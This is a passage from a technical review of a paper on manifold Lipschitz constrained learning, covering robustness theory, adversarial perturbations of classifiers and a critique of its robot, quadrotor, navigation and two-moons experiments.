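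Smoothness is an advantage only under some assumption about the labels. Suppose they come from a function with manifold Lipschitz constant K, and the model has constant L. At a distance r from a training sample, the model's error can exceed its error at the sample by at most (L + K)r. With an error of 0.1 at the sample, L = 0.27, K = 0.33 and r = 0.1, the error at the new point is at most 0.16. A smaller L improves this bound, but a model that must stay smooth will miss a sharp step in the true function.

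A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gives a different reason to care about smoothness. Take N samples with noisy labels in D dimensions and a model with Q parameters. If the model's training error is below the noise level, so that it has fitted some of the noise, its ambient Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

$$\sqrt{ND/Q}.$$

The theorem assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of the data. Uniform data on a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this condition. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L then fits N random labels of ±1 with probability at most about exp(−ND/L²). A class with Q parameters contains about exp(Q) distinguishable functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of them to fit the random labels, Q must be at least about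 ND/L².

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images of 784 pixels. The formula gives 28 with one parameter per image and 1 with 47 million parameters. These values are only orders of magnitude, since the explicit bound includes a factor of 1/512. Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. Using an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead of 784, they predict 1 to 10 million parameters, but call the comparison "highly speculative".

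Their paper also contains the best argument for bounding the largest slope instead of the average. They point out that a function can fit noisy data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, so a penalty on the average may barely increase when a model fits noise. But under the conditions of the theorem, a function with a small Lipschitz constant can't fit the noise.

On manifolds with enough positive curvature, such as spheres, the law holds with the manifold's own dimension in place of D. A curve has no such curvature, and noise is a much worse problem on it. If 1,000 samples are spread evenly along the horseshoe, neighbours are 0.003 apart. If noise makes two neighbouring labels differ by 1, a model that fits both needs a slope of 333, however many parameters it has. This is a good reason not to take ε to 0, as in Remark 2, when labels are noisy. Bubeck and Sellke note that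 their lower bound does not apply if training stops at the noise level, and setting ε at the noise level should have the same effect.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data that don't satisfy isoperimetry. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and Markovian data, in which each sample depends on the one before. The quadrotor problem, where a network predicts position and velocity from the current state, has both features.

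### Robustness on and off the manifold

A manifold Lipschitz constant gives a robustness certificate. Suppose a classifier predicts by the sign of its score, the score at some input is 0.6, and the constant is 2. Moving a distance r along the manifold changes the score by at most 2r, so the prediction stays the same for any move shorter than 0.6/2 = 0.3.

The constant must hold between the samples as well as at them. If the slopes at the samples are at most 2 and the correction in Corollary 1 is 1, the constant is 3 and the certified distance falls to 0.2. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within that distance, so the prediction may still be wrong.

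The certificate's main limitation is that an attacker doesn't have to stay on the manifold. Subtracting 1/2 from the score that climbs evenly along the horseshoe gives the tips scores of −0.5 and 0.5. With a Lipschitz constant of 1/3, the certificate at each tip extends 1.5 along the curve. But the tips are only 0.2 apart in a straight line, and a continuous network's output must cross zero somewhere on that line. So at least one tip can lose its certified sign after a change of 0.1 or less.

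A small step off the manifold can change the output a lot, even when no other part of the manifold is nearby. If the data lie on the line y = 0, the function x/3 + 100y has a manifold Lipschitz constant of 1/3, yet changing y by 0.01 changes the output by 1. Training on the line gives no information about how the function changes with y.

Ordinary adversarial attacks seem to exploit such directions. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) tested this on letter images made by rotating, scaling and shifting characters from 1,000 fonts, so the manifold was known exactly. They attacked a classifier by changing pixels, then looked for the point on the manifold closest to each altered image. The closest point was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. They found the same pattern on handwritten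 characters, where they approximated the manifold using nearby samples.

Stutz and colleagues also searched for attacks that stay on the manifold, by changing the settings a generator uses to produce the image. They found some, but these were much harder to find than the usual attacks, and they change the image in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalization errors, because the altered image could have come from the data. More training data reduced these errors but didn't affect robustness to the usual attacks. A manifold Lipschitz bound should therefore help with errors on plausible inputs, but it probably won't stop an attacker who can change any pixel.

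Constrained learning can also address those attacks, with a different constraint. Chamon and Ribeiro proposed minimizing the ordinary loss subject to a bound on the loss under attack. They suggested drawing perturbation sizes at random, most of them small, so that performance declines gradually as attacks get stronger. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) bounds the worst case. It replaces the largest loss over all allowed perturbations with infinitely many constraints, one for each perturbation, much as problem (3) replaces the largest slope with one constraint per point.

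The dual variables then form a probability distribution over perturbations, concentrated on the most damaging ones, and training draws perturbations from it. This approach gives a theoretical basis for the usual gradient-based attacks and reduces the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. The perturbations can point in any direction in the ambient space, including directions that the manifold gradient ignores.

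## What did the experiments show, and how has later work used the paper?

The theorems do not establish that a smoother function predicts better, so that claim rests on experiments. Cerviño and colleagues ran four: two on recordings from real robots, one in simulation and one on a standard toy dataset. They compared their method, which they call Manifold Lipschitz, with ERM, manifold regularization and a baseline called ambient regularization, using two-layer neural networks throughout. In three of the tests, the results are plain scores:

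| Method | Ground robot on grass (error) | Ground robot on pavement (error) | Quadrotor (error) | Navigation (successes in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.42 | 0.0120 | 0.00666 | 85 |
| Ambient regularization | 0.31 | 0.0065 | 0.00734 | 66 |
| Manifold regularization | 0.38 | 0.0045 | 0.00625 | 77 |
| Manifold Lipschitz | 0.25 | 0.0032 | 0.00036 | 94 |

The new method wins every column. How much that means depends on the size of the tests and the strength of the baselines.

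### The robot tests

For earlier work, Alec Koppel and colleagues had recorded the ground robot, an iRobot Packbot, making turns on grass and on pavement. A physical model uses properties such as the robot's mass and wheel radius to predict where it will go, but friction and sensor delays always cause some error. The network takes the series of speed and turning commands for one run and predicts the average size of the model's error on that run and how much the error varied. Cerviño and colleagues expect smoothness to help because similar runs should have similar errors. They had 195 runs on grass, of which they kept 25 for testing, and 224 on pavement, of which they kept 24.

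The lead on grass is fragile because there were only 25 test runs. The gap to the runner-up is 0.06, or 1.5 in total over those runs. The results table gives no unit, but if the figures are mean squared errors, like the training loss, one prediction off by about 1.2 would account for the whole gap.

It isn't clear that any of the methods does well on grass. The appendix shows three example runs, with average errors of 0.288, 0.919 and 1.01. Guessing the mean of the three for each run would give a mean squared error of 0.10, well below the new method's winning 0.25. If the table gives root mean squared errors, the guess would score 0.32, worse than the new method but better than ERM and manifold regularization. Three runs picked for illustration are too few to show whether the methods do well, but a constant guess would have been a useful baseline.

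The quadrotor, a 32-gram Crazyflie 2.1, took off and flew in circles of radius 0.5 m at a target speed of 0.4 m/s. A motion-capture system and onboard sensors supplied its position, velocity and acceleration 500 times a second, and the network predicted the next position and velocity from the current measurements. Cerviño et al. trained on one 12-second flight and tested on another that closely resembled it, with the same starting point and a similar path. Because the 6,000 test measurements all come from one flight, they are closer to a single test than to 6,000 independent ones.

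### Two values for the quadrotor error

Cerviño and colleagues reported a quadrotor error of 0.00237 for their method in the February 2023 preprint and 0.00036 in the published version. The ranking is the same with either number, but the improvement over ERM grows from 2.8 times to 18 times. In the published main text they call it "an order of magnitude", but the appendix still has "almost 3 times better", which only fits the old number. The training settings are the same in both versions, and neither includes an explanation for the change.

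The old test error of 0.00237 fits the quadrotor run's settings better than 0.00036 does. At the solution of problem (3), the training loss normally equals the tolerance ε, because the method could use any slack to make the function flatter. The run set ε to 0.003, so one would expect a test error of about that size, and 0.00036 is only roughly an eighth of it.

That doesn't rule out the published number, since training can end with the loss well below its bound if the weight μ starts high and falls slowly. Something like this may have happened on pavement, where the test error was 0.0032 with an ε of 0.01. A rerun could show whether it did, starting from the code that Cerviño and colleagues released as smoothbench.

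Both numbers look less impressive next to a simple predictor that copies the current state as its prediction of the next. Between two measurements the drone moves only 0.8 mm, and on a circle of that radius its velocity changes by about 0.6 mm/s. If the data are in metres and seconds, these changes add about 0.000001 to the simple predictor's mean squared error, so nearly all of its error comes from measurement noise.

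The noise can't be large, because it limits the other methods too. If it is independent from one measurement to the next, no model can have an expected squared error below the noise variance, so a test error of 0.00036 implies that the variance is at most about 0.00036. Copying's error includes the noise in both the current measurement and the next, so in steady flight it should be at most about 0.0007, roughly a ninth of the error of ERM or manifold regularization. With the preprint's test error, the limit is about 0.0047, which is still below the errors of all three baselines.

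The baseline networks had probably not learned that the state barely changes in two milliseconds, which looks more like a training problem than a lack of smoothness. The appendix also gives conflicting training lengths, with 1,000 epochs "in all cases" in one sentence and 10,000 in another. If the methods did not all train for the same time, the comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of regularization.

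### Steering around obstacles

The connection between the method and the result is clearer in the simulated test. An agent moves through a 20-by-10 area towards a goal, choosing its velocity at each step. Cerviño and colleagues computed the shortest paths from two starting points and labelled each point on them with the correct velocity. They also covered the free space with a grid of unlabelled points and linked only adjacent ones, so that no link crosses a wall. A trial succeeds if the agent reaches the goal from a random starting point without colliding.

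Ambient regularization did worst, with 66 successes. Cerviño et al. attribute this to its use of straight-line distance, which treats two points on opposite sides of a wall as close and pushes their velocities to be similar, even when the agent should move in different directions at those points. They attribute manifold regularization's 77 successes to how it handles the sharp turns near obstacles.

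The method does better at sharp turns, even though it minimizes the steepest slope, because of the bound on the loss. The labelled paths go around the corners, and the method has to fit them to within ε, however steep a slope those turns require. A fixed penalty can lead to a worse fit at the corners in exchange for smoothness elsewhere. The learned weights λ are largest near the corners, which supports this explanation.

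The lead over ERM, 94 to 85, is about twice the standard error from choosing 100 starting points at random, assuming the two sets of trials are independent. The lead over manifold regularization is about three and a half times its standard error. Neither calculation includes variation between training runs.

### False links between two moons

The two-moons dataset consists of two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class. Cerviño and colleagues labelled one point in each moon and left 200 unlabelled for the network to classify. The task is easy for someone who can see the two moons, but ambient regularization fails because it ignores the unlabelled data.

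Cerviño et al. also tested the methods when the estimated manifold is wrong. The temperature $t$ of the point-cloud Laplacian sets how far apart linked points can be. At $t$ = 0.004 no link joins the two moons, and both manifold methods classify every point correctly. At 0.005 two false links join the moons, and manifold regularization no longer classifies every point correctly. Manifold Lipschitz still does up to $t$ = 0.019, with 217 false links, but fails at 0.02, with 251. The paper counts any score below 100% as a failure, so it is unclear how many points manifold regularization misclassified.

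The average penalty adds up over links, so each additional false link pulls the outputs of the two moons closer together. A bound on the largest slope depends on the steepest link, however many links there are, which could explain why the method does equally well with 2 false links and with 217.

The failure of manifold regularization with only two false links is harder to explain. Suppose the route between the two labelled points, with labels 0 and 1, has eleven ordinary links and one false link, which is third along the route, twice as long as the others and a tenth as strong. Minimizing the weighted sum of squared differences makes the output rise by 1/21 across each ordinary link and by 10/21 across the false one. The output would then jump from 0.10 to 0.57 across the false link, so a cut-off at 1/2 would separate the moons perfectly.

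Minimizing the largest slope makes the output rise evenly with distance instead. The output is then only 0.31 on the far side of the false link, and the first three points of the second moon are misclassified. Manifold regularization should therefore handle a few weak links at least as well, for the same reason it put the steep stretch of the horseshoe where data were sparse. In the experiment, however, Cerviño et al. found that manifold regularization converged to a plane connecting the two labelled points. Surprising results like this usually have an ordinary cause, and the fixed penalty weight of 0.5 is one candidate.

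The published version also adds a plot of this dataset's points using two eigenvectors of the Laplacian, with and without the learned weights λ. The classes are further apart with the weights, but Cerviño et al. note that the comparison is "unfair in our favour" because the weights come from a run that used the labels.

### Weak baselines and missing measurements

In the navigation test, ERM had 85 successes, against 77 for manifold regularization and 66 for ambient regularization. It also beat ambient regularization on the quadrotor. Both regularized baselines reduce to ERM when the penalty weight is zero, so a well-tuned penalty should do about as well as ERM or better. At least in these cases, the penalty weights were too large or the training went wrong. Cerviño and colleagues describe a training set and a test set for the ground robot, but no validation set for choosing the weights.

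Cerviño et al. argue that a tolerance is easier to choose than a penalty weight, but their method has more settings than a penalty does: ε, the step sizes for μ and λ, the starting value of μ and the temperature. A fair test of convenience would give each method the same number of tuning attempts.

Ambient regularization is also a weaker baseline than its name suggests, because in these experiments it is weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. For a two-layer network with hyperbolic tangents, half that sum is an upper bound on the ambient Lipschitz constant, so weight decay does encourage smoothness. But the bound can be very loose, because hidden units with large weights can cancel each other in pairs and leave the function flat.

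Two further comparisons would have separated the effects of the paper's ideas. Running the same primal-dual method with straight-line distances between all pairs of points, which is the paper's problem (4), would show how much using distance along the manifold contributes. Keeping every λ at 1 while μ adapts would show how much adapting λ contributes. Without these comparisons, an improvement over manifold regularization could come from λ, from μ or from a better effective penalty weight.

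Each result is a single number, with no error bars and no mention of repeated training runs. More surprisingly for a paper about smoothness, Cerviño et al. do not report the Lipschitz constants of the trained networks. The λ update already estimates the slope at every sample, so reporting the largest estimate would have taken almost no extra work. Without it, the results on prediction and steering are only indirect evidence about smoothness. Cerviño et al. also ran no adversarial tests, so the robustness certificate is untested.

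### Later work

Cerviño and colleagues' paper appears to have received little public response. Its ICML page has the abstract and a link to the code, but no reviews. The clearest later citation is a passing mention in Chamon's 2024 slides, which doesn't extend the method or test it independently.

Murari, Ghirardelli and colleagues (2026) work on a related problem but do not cite Cerviño et al. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks on Hadamard Manifolds*, they write that they know of no prior work whose main objective is stable neural networks on manifolds. The omission is easier to understand because the two papers set up the problem differently. Murari et al. start from a manifold with a known formula, such as hyperbolic space, and build layers that map points on it to other points on it. No layer can increase distances along the manifold, whatever the training data. Cerviño et al. estimate an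 unknown manifold from samples and train an ordinary network to be smooth on it.

Murari and colleagues ran a kind of adversarial test that the 2023 paper lacks, using attacks that move points along the manifold. In one classification task, accuracy fell from 92.7% on unaltered points to 38.7% under the strongest attack for an unconstrained network, and from 88.7% to 62.6% for the constrained networks. In a second task, the two kinds of network were nearly level. The constrained networks scored 88.6 and the unconstrained networks 88.2 on a measure that averages accuracy over attack sizes. Murari and colleagues trained each network three times and plotted the range. For a separate task, reconstructing covariance matrices, they chose settings on 32 validation cases and tested on 200 others.

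Other recent work studies how to estimate the manifold, a step that Cerviño et al. take for granted. The relevant quantity for false links is the reach, the largest distance such that every point within that distance of the manifold has a single closest point on it. If two points on the manifold are less than twice the reach apart, the shortest route between them along the manifold is at most 57% longer than the straight line. The horseshoe's tips are 0.2 apart, so its reach is at most 0.1. Someone who knew the reach could pick a neighbourhood small enough to exclude all false links.

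The reach is hard to estimate. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) built image datasets in which they control every source of variation, such as rotation and scale, so they can compute the geometry almost exactly. They describe general-purpose estimators as unreliable or difficult to use in that setting, and point out that guarantees often depend on constants that can't be measured on real data. They also cite convergence rates for estimating the reach. On a four-dimensional manifold, halving the error takes about 16 times as many samples if the reach is limited by two parts of the manifold passing close together, and up to about 45 times as many if it is limited by local curvature. These rates assume that the directions along the manifold are already known at each sample.

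*Manifold Hypothesis* (Choi, 2026) studies repeated measurements with Gaussian noise and gives a procedure that can certify that a smooth manifold lies close to the true points. However, this finite approximation does not establish that the points lie exactly on a manifold. In the robot experiments, the true geometry is unknown, so no one can count the false links between runs or states.
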